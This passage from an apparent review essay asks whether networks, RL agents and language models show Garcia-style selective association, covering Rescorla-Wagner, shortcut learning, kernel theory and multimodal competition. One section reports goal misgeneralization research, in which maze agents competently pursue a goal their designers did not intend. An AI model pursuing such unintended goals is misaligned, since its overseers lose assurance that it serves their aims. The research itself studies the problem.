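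Arnold and colleagues evolved 100 agents at a time for 1,500 generations, and repeated this five times. In the run they analysed most closely, learning from reward appeared by generation 3, and neuromodulation began to help at about generation 5. After roughly a hundred generations, the agents performed almost as well with learning from reward switched off, and by the end evolution had reduced the contribution of learning from reward to zero. The final agent scored over 0.9 within five attempts, while a network that used only the standard method took more than 3,000 to reach a high score.

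Reward was still necessary during evolution. When the researchers left out reinforcement learning from the start, evolution found no useful form of learning in 1,500 generations. Neuromodulation improved learning only slightly when it could draw on just a single number from the network. The agents needed the richer information about movement and position to learn quickly.

The simulation supports the general claim that a history of related tasks can build useful assumptions into how a network learns. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that it has limits as a model of biological evolution. For example, many of the mutations pushed offspring towards what their parents had learned instead of being random.

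The simulation does not reproduce a Garcia-type bias. Garcia's test requires two cues and two kinds of consequence, but the agents never had to decide which of two cues had led to an outcome, and there was only one kind of reward. The final agents had also stopped learning from rewards and penalties altogether, whereas Garcia's rats still learned from punishment and were biased in which cue they linked to it.

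## Simple learning rules and small networks: the easier feature wins for every outcome

The flies and simulated agents that researchers evolved had a long history of selection before they faced each new task. Learners without that history show how much of Garcia and Koelling's result an ordinary learning rule can produce by itself. The best-known such rule is a single equation that two psychologists published six years after the bright-noisy-water experiment.

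### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner presented their theory at a conference in 1969 and published it in 1972. On each trial, the strength *V*ᵢ of the association between cue *i* and consequence *k* changes by

Δ*V*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ *b*ₖ (*L* − Σ*V*)

Here Σ*V* is the combined strength of all the cues present, and *L* is the maximum strength the consequence can support. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the cues together led the animal to expect. The other two terms, *a*ᵢ and *b*ₖ, set the speed of learning. According to Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, *a*ᵢ depends on how salient, or noticeable, the cue is, and *b*ₖ on the properties of the consequence. Both lie between 0 and 1.

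The rule's most important feature is that the cues share one error. This explains blocking, because a familiar cue already brings Σ*V* close to *L*.

Suppose a rat tastes a flavour and sees a light at the same time, with *a* = 0.4 for the taste and 0.1 for the light. Let *L* be 1 and let *b* be 0.5 for illness. If the rat starts with no associations, the first illness adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2 to the taste and 0.05 to the light. The error is now 0.75, so the second illness adds 0.15 and 0.0375. The taste gains four times as much as the light on every trial, since both gains contain the same *b* and the same error. Learning stops when the two strengths add up to *L*, so each cue ends with

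*V*ᵢ = *L* × *a*ᵢ / Σ*a*

The taste gets 80% and the light 20%. If shock follows the cues instead and *b* is only 0.2, the first trial adds 0.08 for the taste and 0.02 for the light. The rat needs more trials, but the final shares are again 80% and 20% because *b* cancels out.

The light still gains strength more slowly than the more salient cue when each is trained alone. After *n* pairings, a cue's strength is *L*[1 − (1 − *a*ᵢ*b*ₖ)ⁿ], which rises faster for a more salient cue whatever the consequence.

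| Training | Consequence | Taste | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues together, until learning stops | Illness | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Both cues together, until learning stops | Shock | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Each cue alone, three pairings | Illness | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Each cue alone, three pairings | Shock | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The rule does allow a crossing if the animal has relevant associations before the experiment. If the light already has a strength of 0.6 for shock, only 0.4 remains for the two cues to share. The taste gains 0.32 and the light 0.08, so the light finishes ahead, at 0.68. But a rat with an existing association, rather than just a readiness to form one, would avoid the light before any training, and an experimenter who measured its drinking beforehand, as Garcia and Koelling did, could notice this.

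Some later theories let salience change with experience, and *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026) describes software for comparing several of them. In Nicholas Mackintosh's theory, animals attend most to the cues that have best predicted outcomes. In John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall's theory, they attend most to cues whose consequences are still uncertain. Experiments support both theories, but neither gives a cue different levels of attention for illness and shock. A rat that had learned to attend to tastes would do so whether illness or shock followed.

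Experience might also change *b*ₖ. Several studies had found that people learn more readily about outcomes that were predictable in the past. In *Does learning history shape the associability of outcomes?*, Liu, Livesey and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in six experiments, tracking people's eyes as they waited for animals to appear in caves during a fishing game. They found no reliable effect. Even if the effect exists, a larger *b*ₖ would speed up learning about every cue without changing their order.

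### A term for the pair

To reproduce Garcia and Koelling's result from a standing start, the rule needs a learning rate that belongs to the pair, like the factor *s* in the earlier calculation about delayed illness:

Δ*V*ᵢₖ = *s*ᵢₖ *b*ₖ (*L*ₖ − Σ*V*ₖ)

Now *V*ᵢₖ is the strength of cue *i* as a sign of consequence *k*, and Σ*V*ₖ is the sum of the strengths for that consequence only. If *s* is 0.4 for taste with illness and light with shock, and 0.1 for the other two pairs, taste ends up with 80% of the association with illness and 20% of the association with shock.

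The original rule is the special case in which *s*ᵢₖ is the same for every consequence. In that case,

*s*(taste, illness) × *s*(light, shock) = *s*(taste, shock) × *s*(light, illness)

With the crossed values, the left side is 0.16 and the right side 0.01. Changing *b* or *L* can't repair the mismatch.

The new term, *s*ᵢₖ, describes the crossing without explaining it. Four freely chosen rates can fit any order of four results, so the term is worth adding only if it also predicts something new, such as how the same animals will respond to another flavour.

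A modeller can add *s*ᵢₖ without noticing. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules*, a study of how people adjust their reaching movements, cites the link between taste and nausea and states that the Rescorla-Wagner model can capture the relevance of a cue. In the experiment, a tone and a light with no natural relevance to reaching gained influence only gradually. A low *a*ᵢ for the tone and light is enough to explain this, because the experiment did not compare different kinds of consequence. To model the link between taste and nausea, however, the modeller would have to give the taste one *a* for illness and another for shock, which is equivalent to adding *s*ᵢₖ.

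In *Type theory in human-like learning and inference*, Sosa and Ullman (2022) propose replacing such biases with *types*. In programming, a type specifies what kind of value an operation accepts. Addition takes numbers, so a program that checks types can reject "3 + dog" before calculating anything. Sosa and Ullman suggest that animals group certain cues and outcomes under the same type, so a taste can explain a stomach illness but a light cannot.

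Giving each cue and consequence a type would require fewer values than storing a separate rate for every pair. With 100 cues and 10 consequences, a table of *s*ᵢₖ has 1,000 entries, whereas labelling each item with a type takes 110 labels. A new flavour would also get the right rates as soon as it was labelled.

Types are all-or-nothing, but the animal evidence is graded. Rats have learned to link tastes with shock under other conditions, and a few minutes in a strange cage weakened their aversion to a taste that came before illness. A type system could allow degrees of fit, but it would then be much closer to a table of *s*ᵢₖ with repeated values. Sosa and Ullman call the proposal speculative and say it still needs a formal specification and experiments.

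### Two redundant features in a linear network

Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, note that the Rescorla-Wagner rule is mathematically equivalent to the delta rule, which is used to train networks. The two-feature spam filter described earlier updated its weights with the delta rule, and it gave its two features equal shares because both had the value 1 whenever they appeared.

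Suppose the programmer now codes the word "winner" as 2 instead of 1 and leaves the unknown sender at 1. Both features still appear in the same emails. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an initial error of 1, the first update raises the weight for "winner" by 0.2 and the weight for the sender by 0.1. The filter then multiplies each weight by its feature's value, so "winner" contributes 0.4 to the score and the sender contributes 0.1.

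The larger number counts twice, first in the size of the update and again when the filter uses the weight. If *A*ᵢ is a feature's amplification, the factor by which its values are scaled, the final share of the score is

share of feature *i* = *A*ᵢ² / Σ*A*²

If one feature is amplified twice as much as the other, their shares are therefore 80% and 20%. *A*ᵢ² corresponds to *a*ᵢ in the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

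Suppose the filter also has an output for "urgent", with its own weights starting at 0, and the same two features mark every urgent email. The errors for this output may be larger or smaller, but each update still multiplies a single error by the same pair of feature values, so "winner" takes 80% again.

### Predictivity and availability

Features in real data seldom appear together in every example. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied features that often appear together but sometimes indicate different labels. They separated two reasons a network might rely on a feature, which are its *predictivity*, or how reliably it indicates the correct label in the training data, and its *availability*, or how easily the network can extract and use it.

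They were concerned about shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy feature that works in training but fails elsewhere. For example, a network that identifies waterbirds by the water behind them will misclassify a duck in a field.

Hermann and colleagues built artificial data to vary predictivity and availability independently. Each example belonged to one of two classes and had two hidden numbers, a *core* feature and a *shortcut* feature. The sign of the core feature gave the correct class 90% of the time, and the shortcut was no more reliable. The researchers then mapped both numbers into a list of 100 values, which was the network's only input.

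They changed availability in two ways. *Amplification* multiplied a feature's contribution to the input, as when the programmer coded "winner" as 2. *Nesting* passed a feature through extra layers of random nonlinear transformations, so the network had to undo more steps to recover it.

Relying on the shortcut isn't always a mistake, because even a less reliable feature can carry useful information. The researchers therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. They presented both with 900 test examples covering a grid of feature values, including many in which the features pointed to different classes. Reliance was positive if the decisions followed the shortcut more closely and negative if they followed the core feature more closely. The measure of interest was

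shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

When the two features were equally predictive, networks with eight layers relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. In one series, where the shortcut was 85% reliable and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias toward the shortcut grew as the researchers added layers.

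Nonlinearity also increased the bias toward the shortcut. A nonlinear network applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, between its layers. Without such a function, even a network with many layers computes only a weighted sum of its inputs. Linear networks were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear preference. In a separate experiment that amplified both features equally, networks also preferred a shallow feature to a more deeply nested one.

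The preference also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey made the network rely more on the bird.

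These well-controlled experiments show that networks learn some features more easily than others. But each network learned a single distinction between two classes, so the experiments could not show whether a different outcome would change which feature was easier.

### Why the linear networks were nearly unbiased

The spam filter is also linear, but it gives 80% of the score to the amplified feature, which differs from the linear result because the data are different. The filter's two features always indicate the same label, so any pair of contributions that adds up to 1 fits every email perfectly. The starting point and the sizes of the updates therefore determine how the score is divided.

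Hermann and colleagues' features had a correlation of only 0.6 within each class. When the features disagreed, some ways of dividing the weight between them produced larger errors than others, so training pushed the weights towards a single best solution. Amplifying a feature does not change this solution, because a linear network can compensate for a feature that is 64 times as large by giving it 1/64 of the weight.

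The best division follows from the settings. If *m* is the vector of the features' average values in the positive class and *C* is the matrix of their variances and correlation, the best weights on the original features are proportional to *C*⁻¹*m*. A core feature with 90% predictivity has an average of 1.28, and a shortcut with 85% predictivity has one of 1.04. With a correlation of 0.6, the weights are in proportion to

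core: 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04 ≈ 0.66

shortcut: 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28 ≈ 0.27

So the best classifier weights the core feature about two and a half times as heavily as the shortcut, and amplifying either feature doesn't change that ratio. A linear network still learns the amplified feature first, because the weight on that feature gets larger updates. If training stopped early, the network would look biased, but the bias would shrink with further training.

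When cues always occur together, as the salty taste and the clicks did for Garcia's rats in the lithium experiment, the learner's own preferences determine how it divides credit between them. If the cues sometimes disagree, the data can correct those preferences.

### The kernel argument

The *neural tangent kernel* extends the argument from two weights to some large nonlinear networks. When a network learns from one example, its output on other examples changes too. The kernel *K*(*x*, *x*′) measures how much an update on example *x*′ changes the output on example *x*. Its value may be high for two photographs of lakes because the network processes both with many of the same weights.

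The kernel normally changes during training. But the wider a network is, meaning the more units it has in each layer, the less each weight has to move, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays fixed. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used this limit to study shortcuts. They split the network's outputs over the training set into independent patterns, or directions, *v*ᵢ. Each direction has an *eigenvalue* λᵢ, which sets how fast the network learns it. If the outputs start at zero and training minimises squared error, the error that remains along a direction at time *t* is

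⟨*v*ᵢ, *y* − *f*⟩ = *e*^(−ηλᵢ*t*) ⟨*v*ᵢ, *y*⟩

Here *y* is the list of correct labels, *f* is the list of the network's current outputs, and η is the learning rate. The angle brackets denote how much of a list lies along the direction *v*ᵢ.

Suppose one direction mainly follows colour and has an eigenvalue of 4, while another mainly follows shape and has an eigenvalue of 1. When η*t* reaches 1, the network has removed 98% of the error along the colour direction and 63% along the shape direction.

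The eigenvalues λᵢ depend only on the inputs and the untrained network, while the labels determine how much error there is to remove along each direction. Lim and colleagues did not apply this to several outcomes, but it implies that if one very wide network is trained to predict illness and another to predict shock from the same inputs, both learn the directions in the same order, so no cue can come first for illness and second for shock. If illness and shock also follow the cues on the same trials, the labels are identical and so are the learned functions. Making one consequence twice as large only doubles the output.

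The same holds for two outputs of a single network, which share one kernel in the infinite-width limit. So there is no reason to expect untrained networks of this kind to show the crossed pattern Garcia found.

A network can still use different features for different outcomes if their labels differ. If colour predicts one outcome better and shape predicts the other, the network should use colour for one and shape for the other because of the data, without any prepared association. The effect can be hard to spot when other cues are present. Siegel and Allan describe an experiment in which people diagnosed imaginary patients with either a common or a rare disease. One symptom indicated both diseases with equal probability, yet people who saw it chose the rare disease more often. A simple network trained with the delta rule did the same, although it had no built-in preference for any pairing.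 An experimenter looking for a crossing in networks would therefore have to match the whole pattern of cues across the outcomes, as well as how well each cue predicts them.

### Which features come first

The argument shows that the order of the features is the same for every outcome, but not which feature comes first. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, amplification and nesting affected which came first. Lim and colleagues found that frequency does too. They assumed that the training examples form clusters and that most examples belong to clusters sharing some attribute, such as a watery background. In a linear network, directions that point towards the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

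The attribute can also keep more influence after training ends. For clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another and lie at distance 1 from the origin, the weight of cluster *k* in the final output has the size

*w*ₖ = *π*ₖ / (*σ*² + *π*ₖ)

where *π*ₖ is the fraction of examples in the cluster and *σ*² is the spread within clusters, if all have the same spread. With fractions of 0.9 and 0.1 and a spread of 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, a ratio of about five to one. With a spread of 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91. Imbalance in the data therefore matters much more when the examples within each cluster vary widely.

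Lim and colleagues' linear networks rely on shortcuts, while Hermann and colleagues' were nearly unbiased. These results are compatible because Hermann and colleagues subtracted the reliance of the best classifier for the training data. The formula for *w*ₖ describes the best linear solution for unbalanced data, so the subtraction would remove most of this kind of reliance.

Lim and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks. They added a small patch to the corner of 95% of the handwritten digits in one class and 5% in the other. Larger patches aligned better with the fast directions of the kernel. In a pretrained ResNet-18 tested on photographs of birds and faces, the shortcut aligned better than the correct label. This second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers identified the shortcut by inspecting the network's predictions, and a label that a network has evidently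 learned is likely to align well with its kernel.

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to prove that wide two-layer ReLU networks favour the more available of two equally predictive features. If predictivity differs, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and average value. For the features above, with averages of 1.04 and 1.28, the network would become more sensitive to the shortcut if its amplification were only about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The result establishes which feature the network favours but not how strongly. The proof uses an approximate kernel and assumes that examples vary little within each class, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

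According to a companion theorem, linear networks have no such bias. The theorem concerns whether rescaling a feature changes the shape of the learned function, not how much each feature contributes to the output. The linear function in the proof weights each original feature by its squared amplification times its average value. For two equally predictive features with amplifications of 2 and 1, the split is again 80% to 20%.

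### Where the argument stops

The kernel stays fixed only at infinite width. In a real network, training changes the hidden layers, so the kernel comes to depend on the training labels. Learning about one outcome can then make some features easier to use when learning about the next.

Chance also matters in smaller networks. Each output begins with random weights, so one output may start with stronger connections to the units that respond to colour. If a feature drives *m* hidden units and the output weights come from a normal distribution, the average squared weight varies between outputs by about √(2/*m*) of its typical value, which is 10% for 200 units and 1% for 20,000. Averaging over many random starts should remove a crossing that arose this way.

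Another limit is that a feature may be easier to learn for one outcome than for another. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks relied on a feature with a linear relation to the label rather than a more predictive one with a nonlinear relation. If a bright light signalled one outcome and only a medium brightness signalled another, brightness would be an easier cue for the first. Availability would then depend on the pairing of feature and outcome, but this would result from the task, not the learner's history.

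The argument also assumes a fixed set of examples. A network that learns from reward partly affects which examples it learns from, since only the outputs it produces receive a score. Two kinds of penalty could change its behavior in different ways, and training would then give it different evidence about the cues.

For networks that have already learned something, the argument no longer applies, and a very small one shows why. Let a new cue *i* connect to a hidden unit through a weight *p*ᵢ, and let that unit connect to the output for consequence *k* through a weight *q*ᵢₖ. The cue's contribution to the prediction is *V*ᵢₖ = *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢₖ. A small gradient step that adjusts both weights changes it by approximately

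Δ*V*ᵢₖ ≈ η (*q*ᵢₖ² + *p*ᵢ²)(*y*ₖ − *ŷ*ₖ)

The first bracket does the work of *s*ᵢₖ, and it depends on the consequence through *q*ᵢₖ. Suppose a new flavour and a new light both start with *p* = 0, so neither predicts anything yet. Earlier training with other flavours and lights has left the following values of *q*:

| Hidden unit | *q* to illness | *q* to shock | Share of new learning about illness | Share of new learning about shock |
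|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit for tastes | 2 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Unit for lights | 1 | 2 | 20% | 80% |

If the researcher presents the flavour and light together before illness, the flavour gains associative strength four times as fast as the light. If shock follows them instead, in a fresh copy of the network, the light gains strength four times as fast as the flavour. With small learning steps, these ratios hold until learning stops. The network had no association with either new cue beforehand, so this is a readiness to learn, not an association left over from earlier training.

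This example, which uses invented numbers, shows that gradient descent can produce different learning rates for different cue-outcome pairs without anyone adding them, provided that the network's earlier training linked kinds of cue to kinds of outcome. It does not show that any real pretrained network has the weights in this example.

Such a history does not have this effect if the researcher freezes the hidden layers and trains only a new output layer from zero. Every output then learns from the same fixed features by the same rule, so two features that always appear together divide the learning in the same proportions for every outcome, whatever the width of the network. In one set of experiments, Hermann and colleagues froze the hidden layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They concluded that pretraining can change how available a feature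 is. With the hidden layers frozen, however, pretraining could make a feature easier or harder to learn about only for all outcomes alike. A crossing would require training that changes the hidden layers or starts from output weights that already differ between the outcomes.

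## Networks with several input channels: sound, image, colour and shape

A rat tastes and sees with different organs, but the networks in the shortcut experiments received both features in one list of numbers or one picture. Networks with separate input channels for sound and images match Garcia and Koelling's rats more closely. Engineers build them because two sources of information should be better than one, but a network trained on both sometimes does worse than one trained on the better source alone. Researchers trying to explain this have measured which channel, or *modality*, such networks learn from.

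### Relying on the faster channel

In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed that a network trained on two inputs comes to rely on the one it learns from faster and does not learn properly from the other. They called this the *greedy learner hypothesis*.

Their networks had one branch for each input, with connections that let each branch use information from the other. Each branch made its own prediction, and the network averaged the two. A branch could therefore reduce its error either by learning from its own input or by borrowing from its neighbour. To measure how much the network used input 1 when it already had input 0, the researchers calculated a *conditional utilization rate*:

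*u*(1|0) = (*A*₀ − *A*₀′) / *A*₀

Here *A*₀ is the accuracy of the branch for input 0 when it also receives a signal from input 1, and *A*₀′ is its accuracy after the researchers replace that signal with an average that carries no information about the current example. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images, the rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth signal, while the depth branch was almost as accurate without the colour signal.

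This rate requires a finished network, so Wu and colleagues also defined a *conditional learning speed* that they could follow during training:

*s*(1|0) = log [Σ*μ*(*θ*₀′) / Σ*μ*(*θ*₀)], where *μ*(*θ*) = ‖gradient‖² / ‖*θ*‖²

The weights *θ*₀ process the branch's own input, and *θ*₀′ bring in information from the other branch. For each group of weights, *μ* measures the size of an update relative to the size of the weights, and the sums run over all training steps so far. A high value means the branch is learning mostly from the other branch's input.

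The researchers trained dozens of networks on each of three tasks, varying the learning rate and the random starting weights. The average gap between the two utilization rates was about 0.3 for coloured digits, 0.1 for three-dimensional objects and 0.4 for gestures. When both branches received the same input, the average gap was about zero, so the consistent preference came from differences between the inputs, not from the network's layout. The learning speeds followed the same pattern.

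To rebalance the learning, they added steps in which the branch for the slower input received only an average signal from the other branch and had to learn from its own input. This helped most with the digits, which the network saw once in grey and once in colour. Colour nearly determined the digit in training but predicted it poorly in the test. Ordinary joint training reached 45% accuracy, rebalanced training 91%, and a network that saw only the grey digits 99%. On the other tasks, rebalancing added 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points.

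Each task had a single set of labels, so Wu and colleagues did not vary the kind of consequence, and their results cannot show selective association.

### How a small lead grows

A slight advantage at the start of training can be enough to decide which input a network learns. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved this for a simplified network that processes two inputs separately and adds up the results. Let Γ be the strength of the best match between an input's useful feature and any of the network's units. At first the match is accidental, because the weights are random. Early in training it grows by approximately

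ΔΓ = η *A* Γ^(*q*−1)

where η is the learning rate, *A* is roughly constant and *q* is at least 3. Suppose *q* is 3, *A* is the same for both inputs, and their matches start at 0.010 and 0.009. Because growth depends on the square of Γ, the weaker match has reached only about 0.08 by the time the stronger one reaches 1. If growth were simply proportional to Γ, the weaker match would have reached 0.9. Once the first input accounts for most of the correct answers, little error remains to drive learning about the second.

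An input with a stronger signal is more likely to win, but according to the proof the weaker one still has a real chance. Each class the network has to recognise also has its own winner. A single network could therefore show a crossed pattern by luck, which is another reason to average over many random starts.

Huang and colleagues jointly trained a network to classify items from pictures and text. Its picture branch scored zero on some classes that a picture-only network could recognise, and its text branch failed on others. The labels varied within one network, but pictures and text also differed in how well they identified each class, so the result does not meet the conditions for showing selective association.

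In later theory, chance matters less. According to *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), a network whose weights start near zero first learns to use one input alone, and the statistics of the data determine which. The network may not learn the more useful input first. In the paper's toy example, learning the first input reduced the error less than learning the second. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) adds that earlier training can set the state from which joint training begins, and so determine whether one input dominates. Both papers analyse competition between inputs, not between kinds of consequence.

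### Images win for digits, sound for emotions

Networks do not seem to have a fixed preference for images over sound. In *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the same type of network on two datasets that contain both. The network had to recognise digits in AV-MNIST and the emotion in an actor's speech in CREMA-D. Images were the more informative input in both datasets. After training on both inputs together, the network had learned much more from the images than from the sounds in AV-MNIST, but much more from the sounds in CREMA-D.

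Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout (2025), in *MILES*, found the same reversal. The table shows the percentage accuracy of networks trained on one input alone and of each input's contribution after joint training. The two studies separated the contributions differently, so the figures are best compared within a row.

| Study and dataset | Sound alone | Image alone | Sound after joint training | Image after joint training |
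|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, digits | 39.6 | 65.1 | 16.1 | 55.8 |
| Li and colleagues, emotions | 62.6 | 75.9 | 57.1 | 22.7 |
| Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, digits | 88.9 | 99.0 | 53.9 | 98.5 |
| Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, emotions | 61.9 | 60.7 | 58.2 | 26.6 |
| Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, objects | 97.2 | 79.1 | 71.0 | 29.8 |

The rows for emotions are the most surprising, because the networks relied more on sound than on images even though sound was either no more informative or clearly less informative. How informative each input is therefore does not alone determine which one a network learns.

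The table resembles Garcia and Koelling's in that image is better suited to digits and sound to emotions, but the pictures and recordings changed along with the labels. It is as if Garcia had paired illness with saccharin and a dim lamp, and shock with salt and a bright one. The reversal is good evidence against a fixed preference for one sense, but it could come entirely from differences in the recordings and pictures.

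The importance of text relative to other inputs also varies. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) reports the effect of leaving out one input at a time. Without text, accuracy fell from 78% to 66% on a dataset called MultiHuSE, but only from 83.3% to 82.6% on MUStARD, a collection of sarcastic and sincere dialogue. The second difference is well within the variation between runs. As in the other comparisons, the datasets differ in their inputs as well as their tasks.

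Li and colleagues then slowed the learning of the dominant input, as did Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout. This raised the whole network's accuracy on the emotion task from 61% to 78% in the first study and from 63% to 75% in the second. More recently, Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026) found less benefit in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, which tested several balancing methods, including Li's, on two datasets of opinions expressed in video. With sound and video from the smaller dataset, every method did worse than plain joint training. With text and video, the best gain was 1.2 points, and training each branch separately beforehand worked slightly better.

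Kaffeza and colleagues argue that these methods confuse how fast an input reduces the training error with how much it helps on new examples. The distinction also explains why rebalancing worked so well on the coloured digits, where the slower input happened to be the reliable one. Holding back the faster input gains little when it is also the more useful one. Their study again used one kind of label for each dataset.

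Some recent studies of trained models vary the task more directly. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) blocks the paths along which information travels to the answer in language models that accept sound and video. For questions about visible objects, the information came mainly through the video, while recognising speech drew on both channels. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) describes a test that changed the question but not the clip. The model combined sight and sound more when asked whether a violin was playing the high pitch than when asked which instrument was playing.

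Keeping the clip fixed removes the main weakness of the comparison between digits and emotions. But a question is part of the model's input, not a consequence that trains it. The two questions also require different information, so even a model with no prepared associations should treat them differently. These studies show how trained models use their inputs, not which inputs they learn about most easily.

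### Yellow gems and red lines

The networks in the joint-training studies learned from labels, but other researchers have looked for similar preferences in agents that learn from reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Colour and shape marked the goal equally well, so the reward favoured neither. They then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

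They called this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent still acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The result looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this interpretation by training over 1,000 agents, mostly in batches of 100 that differed only in their random seed. The seed set the initial weights and the mazes used for training.

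They first found that the original test was flawed, because shrinking the picture to the size the agent received made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. In a smaller maze without this problem, most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

A digital picture stores colour in separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is full red plus full green. Against a black background, an agent that has learned to find the goal using the green channel can detect a yellow gem but not a red line, while an agent that uses the red channel can detect both. In a direct test on black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between red and green lines, with many showing no strong preference. This supports the claim that which channel an agent used varied with the seed.

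Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the apparent preference for colour came from this arbitrary choice. Their evidence supports much of that claim, but not all of it. Agents' preferences between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

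Agents trained to reach a red line could detect it only through the red channel. When the researchers offered them a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so an agent using that channel alone could have told them apart only by shape. The researchers had no explanation for this result.

Results from another 512 agents, trained to reach a white line, also suggest a preference for shape over colour. White fills the red, green and blue channels, while yellow leaves blue empty. The researchers singled out only two agents for not preferring a white line to a yellow one, so the others apparently used the blue channel. That should have led them to choose a white gem over a yellow line, but only one capable agent strongly preferred the gem.

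Neither maze study varied the consequence, since reaching the goal always earned the same kind of reward in training. Both studies also show that results from a single agent can be misleading. If Garcia's rats had differed as much as these agents did, groups of ten might have been too small.

### When an earlier goal blocks a new one

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked how an agent's earlier training affects what it learns next. They trained agents to reach objects that each had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Some agents then trained on a second goal. After training, they offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first.

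Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the first maze result. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, went mainly for crosses. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that went mainly for red objects. Black was the weakest feature, perhaps because the walls were black too.

The researchers predicted these choices with a model that closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Each feature has a learning strength, and the features of the goal share a fixed total value. If we ignore the smaller effects of features on each other, the fitted strengths are 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. A cross should then take 66% of the value of a red cross, but a diamond should take only 44% of the value of a red diamond.

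The same arithmetic produces blocking. After training on a red diamond, red already has 56% of the total. If the agent then trains on a red cross, only 44% remains to share, and the cross gets about 29% of the total instead of 66%. In the experiments, agents valued the new shape much less when they already valued the colour. In clear cases, the full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer 79% of the time, compared with 72% for a version that ignored the first stage.

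Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so a surprising result from any one of them may be due to its random seed. The general patterns are more reliable because they hold across 108 agents. In every stage, the agent received 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step, so the model gives each feature a single learning strength. The experiments did not test whether crosses would still outweigh red if the agents had to learn which objects to avoid.

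## Language models: which cues attach easily after pretraining

In an untrained network, the outputs are interchangeable. Swapping the outputs for "illness" and "shock" before training changes the results only by chance. The kernel argument relied on this symmetry. A pretrained language model lacks it because its outputs are words, and pretraining has already tied each word to the contexts in which it usually appears. These include words that a developer might later train the model to give as answers, such as "fiction" or "toxic".

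### How a word's history could favour a cue

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*. It scores each possible next word *k* by comparing *h* with another list, *u*ₖ, that belongs to that word. The score is *u*ₖ · *h*, the sum of the products of matching numbers. Suppose a feature *i* of the text, such as its genre, shifts *h* by *p*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is a fixed direction and *p*ᵢ is the size of the shift. The feature then adds

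*V*ᵢₖ = *p*ᵢ (*u*ₖ · *d*ᵢ)

to the word's score. This is the small two-layer network from earlier, with *u*ₖ · *d*ᵢ in place of *q*ᵢₖ. If training adjusts only *p*ᵢ, a small step changes *V*ᵢₖ in proportion to (*u*ₖ · *d*ᵢ)².

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *u*ₖ · *d*ᵢ is 2 for the word "fiction" with genre and 0.5 for "fiction" with length, and that these values are swapped for the word "long". Genre then gains influence over "fiction" sixteen times as fast as length does, and the ratio is reversed for "long".

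This would count as a readiness to learn only if neither feature affected the answer beforehand. A real pretrained model is probably already more likely to answer "fiction" when it reads fiction. Garcia and Koelling could check for existing preferences by measuring how much their rats drank before training. Experiments on language models need a similar check, because an existing association can look like one the model learned quickly.

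### Examples that fit two rules

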